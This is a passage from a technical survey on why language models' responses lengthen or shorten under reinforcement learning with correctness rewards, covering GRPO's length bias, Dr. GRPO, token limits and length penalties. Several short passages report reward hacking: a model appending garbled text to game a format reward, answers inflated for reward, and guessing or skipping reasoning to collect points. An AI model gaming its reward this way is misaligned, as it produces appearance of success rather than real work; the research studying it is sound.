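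At first, response length rose along with reward under both algorithms. After the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

These results support the view that responses grow longer for two separate reasons. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by length, so the early rise in its response length must have another cause. An obvious candidate is that longer responses succeed more often and are therefore reinforced. The later growth under GRPO came with little improvement in reward and disappeared when the two divisions were removed. The effect was clear in the wrong answers, where the theory predicts it. A general tendency of zero RL to produce long text wouldn't explain that pattern.

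Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so comparing it with GRPO can't show how much the length division contributes by itself. A run that dropped only $1/|o_i|$ would have separated their effects. The model is also small, and the published comparison covers one pair of runs on it, so some of the gap could be chance.

A second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B, which is much weaker at mathematics than the Qwen models. When the Llama model was trained with GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, the pattern R1-Zero is known for. With Dr. GRPO, most of the growth in length disappeared. Liu and colleagues warn that a researcher who saw only the GRPO curves could easily conclude that long reasoning had emerged in Llama too.

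The Llama models' accuracy depended far more on earlier training than on the loss. Dr. GRPO raised the base model's average over the five benchmarks only from 3.3% to 6.8%. It raised the average from 6.0% to 14.8% after Liu and colleagues further pretrained the model on mathematical web text, and from 0.1% to 20.7% after they continued that pretraining on questions joined to their solutions.

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight GPUs. It scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of the 30 problems, and averaged 51.4% over the five benchmarks. This was a leading result for a 7B model at the time. They measured an average of 45.9% for Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7B model with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The two models differ in starting point, data and template, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the loss function, but the result does show that a run without the two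 divisions can reach high accuracy.

### Does it explain R1-Zero?

Liu and colleagues begin from R1-Zero's length curve, and their measurements can help check how much of it their explanation covers. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions. Wrong answers averaged about 1,040 characters for the base model and about 8,210 for R1-Zero, while right answers averaged about 620 and about 4,970.

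Right and wrong answers both became roughly eight times as long. The loss explanation can't easily account for the growth in right answers, because dividing by length should favor shorter ones. Part of that growth comes from the mix of questions, since R1-Zero solves harder problems than the base model and these need longer solutions. But the base model's wrong answers, which came disproportionately from hard questions, averaged only about 1,040 characters, so a change in the mix can't easily explain the 4,970-character average for R1-Zero's right answers.

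A defender of the explanation could reply that training on wrong answers may lead a model to write longer responses even to questions it gets right, because it has no way to identify those questions in advance. This is plausible, and the response lengths alone can't rule it out. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek divided by response length in this run. The explanation is better supported for GRPO runs whose code is public.

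### The charge against PPO code

Hu and colleagues describe their method as plain PPO, and Liu and colleagues agree that PPO's formula has no length bias. This criticism therefore applies to Hu and colleagues only if the code departs from the formula.

Liu and colleagues examined the PPO loss in five open-source projects: three general-purpose libraries (TRL, OpenRLHF and verl) and two replications of R1-Zero (SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). All five computed the loss as a masked mean over each response. Liu and colleagues note that this practice is older than GRPO, and they suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining. Pretraining code packs text into rows of a fixed length, so taking the mean of a row divides by a constant and does no harm. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so dividing by the length of each one introduces a bias.

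Dividing each response's loss by its token count is still common. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, part of a course on training language models after pretraining, includes sample code that does this for both PPO and GRPO. Lambert also writes PPO's formula with a division by the number of tokens. Whether the code departs from PPO therefore depends partly on which formula one takes as the definition, but it departs from the policy gradient either way.

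The division should affect PPO in much the same way as GRPO. With Hu and colleagues' settings, the penalty on a token in a wrong answer equals the value model's predicted chance of success at that point, and dividing by length shrinks this penalty more in longer responses. But the effect may be weaker than in GRPO. Once a response has clearly gone wrong, a good value model predicts a near-zero chance of success, so the remaining tokens have almost no penalty for the division to reduce.

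SimpleRL-Zero is easy to confuse with SimpleRL-Zoo, a later study by largely the same researchers. SimpleRL-Zero, an early 2025 project presented in a blog post, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on about 8,000 problems. SimpleRL-Zoo used GRPO with per-token averaging, so the criticism that per-response averaging inflates length applies only to SimpleRL-Zero. The growth in length that SimpleRL-Zoo found in most of its models therefore can't come from per-response averaging, which is substantial evidence for the correctness reward as the cause.

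#### Sample packing

A masked mean over a row divides by the length of one response only if the row holds one response. Many training programs use sample packing, which places several responses end to end in a row to waste less computation on padding. The same code then divides by the total number of response tokens in the row, so all responses in that row share a divisor.

In the example with four responses, packing all of them into one row would give a divisor of 1,600. Every token in a wrong answer would then have a weight of −0.00036, whatever the answer's length, which would remove the bias within the group. If one row instead held the right answer and the 800-token wrong answer, and a second row held the two shorter wrong answers, the divisors would be 1,000 and 600. Tokens in the 800-token answer would have a weight of −0.00058, and tokens in the two shorter ones −0.00096. The largest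 penalty on a token in a wrong answer would be 1.7 times the smallest, compared with 4 times when each response has its own row.

If a program fills every row close to a fixed capacity, the divisor is nearly constant and the code works almost like Dr. GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also mentions that packing spreads the length normalization more evenly over the responses in a batch.

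This weakens the case for a length bias in Open-Reasoner-Zero but doesn't refute it. Liu and colleagues audited the loss functions, which don't determine what the rest of the program puts in each row. Showing that a particular run was biased would require knowing whether packing was on, how full the rows were and whether responses to the same question were placed together. The audit does show that a PPO formula on paper doesn't guarantee an unbiased update, so Hu and colleagues' choice of PPO doesn't rule out the loss function as a cause of the length growth.

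### A parallel argument from equal credit

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They argue that when the only reward comes at the end and every token in a response has the same advantage, GRPO treats the whole response as one choice, which is either right or wrong.

On this basis they argue that GRPO comes close to filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, which samples responses from the current model, checks the answers, and uses fixed weights to raise the probability of right responses and lower that of wrong ones. The two methods give similar results on easy problems. After training on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 78.2% with GRPO and 76.4% with the fine-tuning method. On Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, the scores were 71.4% and 65.9%.

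Their account of length, like Liu and colleagues', treats right and wrong answers separately, but it adds that the reasoning works like an extension of the prompt, because the grader checks only the final solution. When reasoning leads to a wrong solution, the update penalizes it more heavily if it is short, which moves the model toward longer reasoning. When the solution is right, the update favors shorter reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't shrink to nothing because the model can rarely solve a hard problem without any.

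To test this, Samineni and colleagues tracked the length of Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses during training on Countdown. Under GRPO, correct responses grew only slightly longer, while incorrect ones first became shorter and then much longer. Fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect responses produced the same pattern. When they fine-tuned on correct responses alone, both lengths stayed roughly level, but accuracy reached only 53.6%, about 18 points below GRPO.

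So the growth in this experiment depended on training against wrong answers. Samineni and colleagues name the equal division of credit as the main cause, but their evidence doesn't establish this because they didn't run a version that trained on wrong answers without dividing by length. Selection could also raise the average length of wrong answers, even if the model's responses to each puzzle stayed the same. As accuracy improves, the wrong answers that remain come increasingly from hard puzzles, where attempts tend to be longer.

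Equal credit and division by length are also separable, though the wording of this view tends to obscure that. Dr. GRPO also gives every token in a response equal credit, but each token gets the full advantage (scaled by a constant) instead of a share that shrinks with length. The derivation above shows that this is an unbiased way to raise average reward. Equal credit makes learning noisy, but it doesn't by itself make a long wrong answer preferable to a short one.

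Mu and colleagues come closer to the missing comparison, although they were studying a different question. They trained a 1.5B model on only its correct responses or only its incorrect ones, and repeated both runs with the length bias removed. The model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so this isn't zero RL. Removing the bias lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points on AIME 2024 and on AMC 2023, another set of competition problems.

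They report accuracy rather than length, but they also tested each model with responses capped at 8,192 tokens, which gives a rough idea of how much it relied on longer ones. Under standard GRPO, the cap lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 5.3 points for the model trained on wrong responses and 3.8 points for the model trained on right responses. With the bias removed, the drops were 4.9 and 3.7 points. If the length division were the main reason that training on wrong answers leads to long responses, removing it should have closed the gap between these drops. The gap narrowed from 1.5 points to 1.2, a change small enough to be noise.

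## The view that format and length terms are still needed

Some researchers accept that a correctness reward can teach a base model to reason, but argue that the reasoning then needs further control. Tang and colleagues, who make this case most fully, object that plain zero RL produces responses that are redundant and hard to read, and that it doesn't match the length of a response to the difficulty of the problem.

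Their reward has no length term. It adds 1 for a correct final answer and 1 for using the required think and answer tags. They instead control length through the token limit, the choice of fine-tuning examples, the way they average the loss, and the system prompt, an instruction that precedes the question.

### Ring-Zero's four stages

Tang and colleagues put two base models, one with a trillion parameters and one with 104 billion, through the same four stages.

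Training starts with reinforcement learning under a token limit that doubles every 800 steps, from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The loss is summed over tokens and not divided by response length. Because base models tend to write short responses, Tang and colleagues chose this loss to encourage some of the growth in length that they later criticize.

The next step was self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own output. Long responses had become a technical problem as well as an expense. One program generates the responses and another computes the gradients, and small numerical differences between the two build up over long responses and can make training collapse. Tang and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, kept the shortest correct one, and had the model remove any passages it judged redundant. They then fine-tuned the original base model on these shortened responses.

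Reinforcement learning then resumes without the KL penalty and with the loss averaged over the tokens in each response. Tang and colleagues expected this averaging to hold length down, and it did in their ablation, although Liu and colleagues blame the same division by response length for length growth.

In the last stage, Tang and colleagues sorted the questions into three tiers of difficulty, each with its own token limit and system prompt. A user can later choose a tier through the prompt. The table shows the trillion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2026 and on the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a harder contest.

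| Stage | AIME 2026 (%) | HMMT Feb. 2026 (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First reinforcement learning | 84.2 | 66.2 | Not listed |
| Self-distillation | 88.1 | 71.2 | Not listed |
| Second reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 78.1 | Not listed |
| Tiers: Low (limit 4,000) | 68.8 | 52.5 | 2,353 |
| Tiers: Medium (limit 16,000) | 90.8 | 74.1 | 8,085 |
| Tiers: High (limit 64,000 or more) | 91.4 | 78.4 | 20,817 |

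Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose by 8.3 points over the first three stages, so training on shortened responses evidently did no lasting harm. But each stage also added training, and the results include no run that continued the first stage for the same time. The scores therefore show that length control is compatible with high accuracy, but not that it caused the gains.

The Medium tier uses about 39% of the High tier's tokens and scores only 0.6 points lower on AIME 2026, but it scores 4.3 points lower on the harder contest. The Low tier uses 11% of High's tokens and scores more than 20 points lower on both.

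Training one model for three lengths also lowered the High tier's accuracy on AIME 2026. The tier's limit is 64,000 tokens in the method description but 128,000 in the results, which use a technique that doubles the model's context. With the same technique, the model from the previous stage scored 93.2%, 1.8 points more than High. Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortage of very long training examples and interference from the shorter tiers.

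### Length inertia

The main evidence for controlling length is what Tang and colleagues call length inertia. Responses to questions that the model answered correctly on its first attempt kept growing during training. They ran this test, like all their ablations, on the 104B model to save computation. One weakness of the test is that the set of questions can change as the model improves. If harder questions join the set, average length will rise even if no individual question gets a longer answer.

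Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, avoided this problem by keeping the set fixed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a correctness reward and a limit of 4,096 tokens. At each of five checkpoints, they selected the competition problems that the model solved in at least 28 of 32 attempts, then followed those problems through the rest of training. Accuracy on all five sets stayed roughly level while the responses lengthened.

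By step 400, responses to the problems chosen at step 100 were 43% longer than at the shortest checkpoint accurate enough to serve as a reference. This comparison exaggerates the growth a little, because the shortest checkpoint is partly short by chance. The set also contained only 26 problems. Still, responses grew steadily longer in all five sets, which makes it hard to dismiss length inertia as a change in the mix of questions.

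#### Does more text earn more reward?

The model receives the reward once per response, whatever its length. Tang and colleagues therefore can't be literally right when they suggest that the model finds a "lazy shortcut" in which generating more tokens is a safer way to secure a high cumulative reward. When all 16 responses to a question earn full reward, every advantage is zero, and the reward doesn't push the model toward longer or shorter responses.

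Liu and colleagues' derivation showed that a plain sum of the loss over tokens doesn't create a preference for length that the reward lacks. This contradicts a more charitable reading of the view, which is that the summed loss favors long responses.

If longer responses really are right more often on hard questions, the puzzle is only why the habit spreads to easy ones.

Wan and colleagues offer an answer. Hard questions still produce a mixture of right and wrong responses, so they dominate the update. The same parameters serve every question, so an update from hard questions also changes the responses to easy ones. For a possible next token $a$ after some text $s$ in an easy question, the change in log-probability is approximately

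$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\approx\eta\,\rho_H\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{\top}g_H,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\rho_H$ is the share of hard questions in training and $g_H$ is their average update direction. The change is zero only if the two gradients happen to be perpendicular. If the update makes "wait" more likely in hard problems, it will probably do the same in easy ones, and once every easy response is correct, no advantage pushes back.

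If this explanation is right, harder training data should lengthen answers to easy problems more. Wan and colleagues tested this by training only on problems that the base model solved in at most four of eight attempts. Excess length on easy problems rose from 43% to 55%, while the gain in overall accuracy stayed at 11.8 points.

*Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation, reached independently. The researchers followed questions that the model already solved at the start of training, and found that responses grew on both training and test questions. Words such as "however" and "wait" became more frequent on both easy and hard problems, especially hard ones. Their GRPO formula divides by response length, so responses can grow without the summed loss that Tang and colleagues criticize. Supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward, also lengthened the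 responses.

Spillover supports part of each view. The correctness reward may well cause the lengthening by reinforcing longer reasoning where it helps. But the reward cannot directly remove the extra length on questions the model always gets right, which is a good reason to want another control.

### What the token limit does

Tang and colleagues also trained the 104B model with limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. With the larger limit, responses were nearly twice as long on average but earned only a little more reward. They conclude that the model uses the length it is allowed regardless of difficulty. Average length isn't enough to show this, because the extra tokens may have gone mainly to hard problems.

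The 16,000-token run isn't a neutral baseline either, because a tighter limit favors shorter responses. *PAEC* (2026) calls this an implicit selection pressure. Its 3,072-token limit truncated about a tenth of responses at the start of training and fewer later. So the smaller limit may account for part of the difference in length between the runs. Either way, the second 16,000 tokens added little reward.

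The timing of a larger limit also matters. When Wan and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens from the start, the excess on easy problems at step 240 was 37%, against 16% with a limit of 4,096, and the 8,192-token run began to collapse soon afterward. When they instead raised the limit at step 300, the excess 100 steps later was 39%, slightly below the 43% in the run that kept the smaller limit, and accuracy had improved a little more. These results support raising the limit during training, as Ring-Zero did in its first stage.

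Limits have side effects, however. Tang and colleagues noticed that the trillion-parameter model sometimes abandoned a long derivation and guessed, which they call "context anxiety". In one example, the problem asks how many triangles appear in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal. After a remark about the time already invested, the response gives 20 as an educated guess. The grid has 11 horizontal and 11 vertical lines, so there are 121 ways to pair a horizontal line with a vertical one. All but the 11 pairs that meet on the diagonal form a triangle with it, so the correct answer is 110. The reward makes such guesses worthwhile because a wrong guess in the right format still earns the format point, while a truncated response earns nothing.

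### DAPO's overlong penalty

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced an early and widely copied way to handle responses that exceed the length limit. They trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A truncated response counted as wrong even if its reasoning was sound up to that point, and they suspected that this noise in the reward was harming training.

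Their first remedy was overlong filtering, which leaves truncated responses out of the loss. They then added a length term to the reward, the soft overlong punishment:

$$R_{\text{length}}(o)=\begin{cases}0, & |o|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|o|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|o|\le L_{\max}\\[8pt] -1, & |o|>L_{\max}.\end{cases}$$

$L_{\max}$ is the token limit, 20,480 in their run, and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of the penalty zone, 4,096. Responses up to 16,384 tokens are therefore not penalized. A right answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the zone, scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A right answer at the limit scores 0, which is still higher than a short wrong answer scores, so giving up correctness for brevity never raises the score.

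It also does not stop a model from using 5,000 tokens instead of 500 on an easy question. DAPO's final version leaves out every question whose responses are all right or all wrong, so questions the model always gets right don't directly influence length there either.

Plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, and Yu and colleagues then added their changes one at a time. Filtering overlong responses raised accuracy to 36%, a higher upper clipping bound to 38%, the soft length penalty to 41% and per-token averaging to 42%. Leaving out questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong brought it to 50%. Nine of the 20 points gained came with the two treatments of overlong responses, but the size of each gain may depend on the order of the changes. Hu and colleagues came within two points of DAPO's final score from the same base model with no length term, so the penalty is hardly essential.

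#### When filtering helps

Later work suggests that filtering is most useful under a short limit. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, reports clear benefits at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but only small benefits at 20,000, where filtering also made responses longer. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that filtering helped in early training stages but hurt in the final stage, when the limit was 32,000 tokens. In that stage, the model trained without filtering was more accurate and more concise.

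A likely reason is that short limits cut off a lot of sound reasoning. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), about 40% of responses hit an 8,000-token limit at the start of training. Under a long limit, more of the truncated responses may be endless repetition, and filtering them out removes the penalty for repeating. But the Skywork researchers saw no clear gain from filtering even at 8,000 tokens.

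*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, supports the idea that truncated responses help restrain length. It reports that length grew faster when the researchers filtered more truncated responses, and that filtering 30% of them had almost the same effect as filtering all of them. Training was most stable when the researchers filtered only truncated responses that met further conditions, such as containing no repetition.

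### Later length terms

Many later methods penalize length well below the token limit. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, explain why simply adding such a term can go wrong. Let $S$ be a score that is higher for shorter responses and $\lambda$ its weight. With a total reward of $R+\lambda S$, the GRPO advantage is

$$\hat A=\frac{(R-\mu_R)+\lambda(S-\mu_S)}{\sigma},$$

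where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the group averages and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total reward. If every response is wrong, $R-\mu_R$ is zero and only brevity counts. The weight then cancels as well, because $\sigma$ shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$. Even a tiny length bonus can thus push the model at full strength toward giving up early on hard problems.

Li and colleagues instead multiply the correctness reward by $1/(1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the response's length, $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ is 0.33. A wrong answer still gets zero, while a right answer gets about 0.75 at average length and 0.60 at twice that. On AIME 2024, a 7B model trained this way scored 60.1% and used 7,923 tokens on average, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens with GRPO. The model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so this isn't zero RL.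 Other methods in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) penalize length only in correct answers, or turn the penalty off when accuracy drops.

Wan and colleagues do not change the reward. When all responses to a question are correct, their method trains the model to stay close to a slightly older, averaged version of itself. It uses ordinary reinforcement learning for the other questions. In their main comparison, the change in response length on easy problems went from a 19% increase to a 4% reduction. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 44.2%, and responses to hard problems became longer. This is strong evidence that a model can stop lengthening its answers to easy problems without losing the ability to reason at length.

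Length penalties may matter more outside mathematics. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), when models were trained without a penalty, their final answers grew rapidly while the thinking before them stayed about the same length. With a penalty, both grew at a moderate pace. The researchers attribute the rapid growth in answer length to reward hacking that favored longer responses, a risk that is smaller when a program checks only a short mathematical result.

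### The reply from the correctness-only side

Defenders of a plain correctness reward answer that added terms can limit exploration. Their best evidence is He and colleagues' experiment, in which a DAPO-style length penalty lowered accuracy. This conflicts with DAPO's own result, possibly because the experiment's penalty began at roughly 11,000 tokens, for a model whose responses already averaged 7,000 to 8,000. It therefore probably affected many more responses than DAPO's did early in training.

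Without a penalty, the same model averaged 54.9% over nine benchmarks. ProRL-V2, a project that used scheduled length penalties and nine training stages, averaged 53.1% from the same starting model with about twice as many training tokens. Wan and colleagues also found that a penalty lowered accuracy from 29.5% to 22.6% on a task where a model searches for information over many turns.

Models can also game the added terms. Under a looser format rule, Tang and colleagues' 104B model appended garbled text after its answers, and its responses grew longer with no gain in reward.

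Tang and colleagues' larger model further supports the correctness-only view. They needed a hand-designed reward to get structured layout and self-checking from the 104B model, but say that the trillion-parameter model developed both, including step headings, without one. The larger model also learned faster, reaching 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one was at 71.7% after 5,200. Like Hu and colleagues, they connect this to Sutton's "bitter lesson".

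Tang and colleagues overstate their case when they say the larger model's behavior emerged without auxiliary rewards, because they used a format reward throughout training. Their comparison also does not show that larger models need no length control. They trained the trillion-parameter model with a growing token limit and then on shortened responses, and they tested alternative limits and losses only on the 104B model.

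## When a correctness reward makes responses longer or shorter

A correctness reward can change response length on any question where right and wrong responses differ in length. The effect is easiest to calculate for an idealized learner whose loss has no length bias, unlike the loss that Dr. GRPO corrects.

### The covariance between length and reward

Take a single question and treat each complete response as one action. Every possible response $o$ has a score $z_o$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{z_o}$. An ordinary gradient step would change the scores of common responses more than those of rare ones. A natural-gradient step, which measures its size by the change in probabilities instead of the change in parameters, removes that extra weight. Each score then changes by $\eta\,(R(o)-\bar R)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar R$ is the average reward on the question. For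 a small step, the probabilities change by

$$\Delta\pi(o)\approx\eta\,\pi(o)\,(R(o)-\bar R).$$

Multiplying by length and summing over all responses gives the change in expected length:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}|o|\approx\eta\sum_o\pi(o)\,|o|\,(R(o)-\bar R)=\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(|o|,R).$$

The covariance is positive if longer responses tend to earn more reward and negative if shorter ones do. With a 1/0 reward it takes a simple form. Let $p$ be the share of right responses, $\ell_c$ their mean length and $\ell_w$ the mean length of wrong ones. The average of length times reward is $p\,\ell_c$, and the average length is $p\,\ell_c+(1-p)\,\ell_w$, so

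$$\operatorname{Cov}(|o|,R)=p\,\ell_c-p\,\bigl[p\,\ell_c+(1-p)\,\ell_w\bigr]=p(1-p)(\ell_c-\ell_w).$$

Suppose a quarter of the responses are right, and that right responses average 600 tokens and wrong ones 400. The overall average is 450 tokens and the covariance is 0.1875 × 200 = 37.5. A step with $\eta=0.1$ lengthens the average response by about 3.75 tokens. If we swap the two means, the average starts at 550 and falls by the same amount. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the change larger but cannot reverse it.

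The example also shows that length growth is limited for an idealized learner. Every correct response gets the same boost, so correct responses still average 600 tokens however long training lasts. The overall average approaches 600 as the success rate approaches 1, but doesn't go beyond it. DeepSeek-Math-7B's average response length grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200. This mechanism alone could produce that growth only if the model's correct responses already averaged more than 1,200 tokens before training.

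A real network shares its parameters across responses and questions. It may learn from many problems that checking a result helps, then write several checks into one response, making that response longer than any it wrote before. Large growth probably depends on this kind of generalization, which the formula leaves out. Shared parameters can also lengthen answers to questions whose own covariance is zero, as in length inertia.

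### Comparing responses to the same question

The covariance between correctness and length has to be measured within each question. Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 attempts right on an easy problem, where right responses average 250 tokens and wrong ones 200. On a hard problem it gets 2 of 10 right, and the averages are 850 and 800. Right responses are 50 tokens longer on both problems, so the reward favors longer responses. But if the two problems are pooled, right responses average 370 tokens and wrong ones 680, because most of the wrong ones come from the hard problem. Published comparisons often pool questions, which can easily reverse the apparent direction.

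Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, measured both versions. They trained instruction-tuned 3B models, so these are not zero RL runs. Some of their rewards use the probability the model gives to the reference answer after writing its reasoning, or the logarithm of that probability. The plain probability equals the expected value of a correctness reward that requires an exact match. Before training the Llama model, they sampled 1,000 pieces of reasoning from it for each of 100 problems per dataset and correlated length with reward.

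| Reward and data | Correlation, pooled | Correlation, within questions | Length early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, proofs | Slightly positive | Clearly negative | Collapsed |
| Log-probability, MATH | Negative | Negative | Dipped, then recovered |
| Probability, MATH | Slightly negative | Slightly positive | No dip |

The correlation within questions agreed with the early change in length in all three cases, while the pooled correlation was misleading in two. This is the closest published test of the covariance argument, though it covers only three cases on one model.

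Rewarding a model with the probability of the reference answer can affect length differently from rewarding it with the log-probability, because the logarithm magnifies differences between small probabilities. An increase from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 0.0009 to the probability reward and about 2.3 to the log-probability reward. Before training, the model predicted the reference answer better straight after the question than after its own reasoning, so the log-probability reward initially favored shorter reasoning. On proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting.

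Kwiatkowski and colleagues then fine-tuned a model to predict answers that followed its own reasoning, and trained it again. Its reasoning now settled at 100 to 200 tokens instead of about 5. This supports the explanation, because reasoning stayed longer when they reduced its disadvantage. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty on short reasoning also prevented the dip, but performance suffered. They say they cannot fully explain the pattern. They measured the correlation only before training, so the later recovery on MATH remains unexplained.

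Small correlations predict final length poorly. With the probability reward, Llama's reasoning on MATH shortened from 327 to 314 tokens with groups of 32 and lengthened from 332 to 346 with groups of 4.

The correlation between length and correctness can also change during training. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that, within groups, shorter responses were more often correct at first, but this advantage weakened over time. The runs included length penalties, so the correctness reward was not the only thing shortening the responses. The trend still makes sense, because once a model has dropped its redundant text, further cuts start to remove useful reasoning.

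### Easy and hard training data

If the covariance drives length, length should depend heavily on the choice of training problems. *SimpleRL-Zoo* compared three training sets of about 8,000 problems each. The easy set combined GSM8K with level 1 of MATH, the medium set covered MATH levels 1 to 4, and the hard set covered MATH levels 3 to 5.

Qwen2.5-7B reached lower accuracy and wrote shorter responses when trained on easier data. On the easy set, its responses shrank during training. This fits the covariance argument if extra text rarely helps with grade-school problems but a check or a second approach often determines whether the model solves a competition problem. The researchers did not report the lengths of right and wrong responses to each question, so the result does not test the argument directly.

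Mistral-7B, by contrast, became less accurate as the data got harder. On the hard set, its responses grew much longer with no improvement in accuracy. The researchers call this training collapse and attribute it to the model rarely finding an answer that earned a reward.

The formula does not predict Mistral's growth. At a success rate of 1%, a 200-token difference between right and wrong responses gives a covariance of only about 2, compared with 37.5 in the earlier example. With eight responses per question, 92% of groups would contain no right answer, so their advantages would all be zero. A likelier cause, though nobody has tested it on the Mistral run, is how a network responds to penalties. When the idealized learner makes a wrong response less likely, the lost probability spreads over the other responses in proportion to how likely they already were. A network may instead shift it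 to text it rarely produced before, which would fit the incoherent, mixed-language responses the researchers found.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that response length also depended on the training data in a model that handles both images and text. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one probability ratio for the whole response. Response length collapsed when they trained on ViRL39K, a set of visual and scientific reasoning problems, but grew when they added the competition problems from DAPO. They attribute the difference to the more complex reasoning that the DAPO problems require.

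Their reward also included terms for format and for overlong responses, and they argue that GSPO itself favors short answers. These settings may have amplified the effect of the data, because when a loss favors short correct answers, easier data produces more correct answers and therefore more pressure to shorten. The settings alone can't explain why the two runs moved in opposite directions.

The usual filtering of training data may also contribute to length growth. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) points out that researchers often discard very easy problems to save computation, which leaves mostly medium and hard ones that need long solutions. The paper proposes keeping moderately easy problems to limit length, with an ordinary 1/0 reward. The model still gets some of these problems wrong, so their covariance in the formula isn't zero, and it will often be negative.

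### Runs in which responses shrank

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained with a conventional reward based on whether the answer was right. A right answer scored 100, a wrong one in the required format 10 and an unreadable one 0, so the reward did not depend on correctness alone. The table shows their results with groups of 32, averaged over two runs. DeepScaleR is a set of about 39,000 mathematics problems with short answers.

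| Model and data | Reasoning tokens before | Reasoning tokens after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 327 | 321 | 17.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DeepScaleR | 355 | 295 | 10.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 222 | 452 | 21.2 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DeepScaleR | 218 | 454 | 14.0 | 38.3 |

With the same reward and data, Qwen's reasoning doubled in length while Llama's stayed level or shrank, so the starting model affects whether responses get longer or shorter. Accuracy more than doubled in every case. Some of that gain probably came from better formatting, because the grader required an exact match inside answer tags.

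On some tasks, a short answer scores as well as a long one. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. With a reward for the answer alone, responses quickly became shorter. Adding a format reward kept them near their original length, but accuracy ended up about the same. With the format reward, nearly all responses contained Python code, up from 35% before training, yet the model did not work through the code to get its answer. The researchers suspect that both versions relied on similar rules of thumb, which would mean the longer responses contained little useful reasoning.

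*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model trained with plain GRPO to answer questions about audio ended up writing almost nothing. The researchers interpret this as a shortcut, because the model could earn the reward without writing out any reasoning. When they added a reward for reasoning quality, responses kept growing until the researchers also penalized length.

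### Token limits and discounting

A token limit can make a correctness reward favor short responses even when longer reasoning is better. Suppose a model's short responses to a question are right 40% of the time, and its long ones would be right 60% of the time if it could finish them. Without a limit, the reward favors the long responses. If a limit cuts off half of the long responses at random, only 30% of them still earn a reward, so the reward favors the short ones. This happens whenever the limit cuts off more than a third of the long responses.

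In the formula, truncated responses raise $\ell_w$, the mean length of wrong responses. The resulting pressure to shorten responses is negligible while they are far below the length limit and increases as they approach it. Length can therefore level off below the limit even when longer reasoning would still help, and rise again when researchers raise the limit, as it did in R1-Zero.

The limit can also shorten responses at the start of training, when many base models keep generating text after answering or fail to stop. Removing that text doesn't reduce accuracy and lets more answers count.

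In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B to write short Python programs, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The median response became shorter in both models, while Qwen's average score on held-out problems rose from 0.49 to a peak of 0.90. Early responses were sometimes repetitive and ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Plesner and colleagues suggest that shorter responses may have helped the models finish, but they did not measure how many responses the limit cut off. They also penalized responses without a code block and divided each response's loss by its length, so the token limit is only one possible cause of the shorter responses.

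*SortedRL* (2026), a study of how to schedule training batches, reports that longer responses tended to score lower, partly because they were more likely to hit the length limit and be cut off. But the longer and shorter responses were to different questions, and harder questions need longer answers, so truncation may account for only a small part of the gap.

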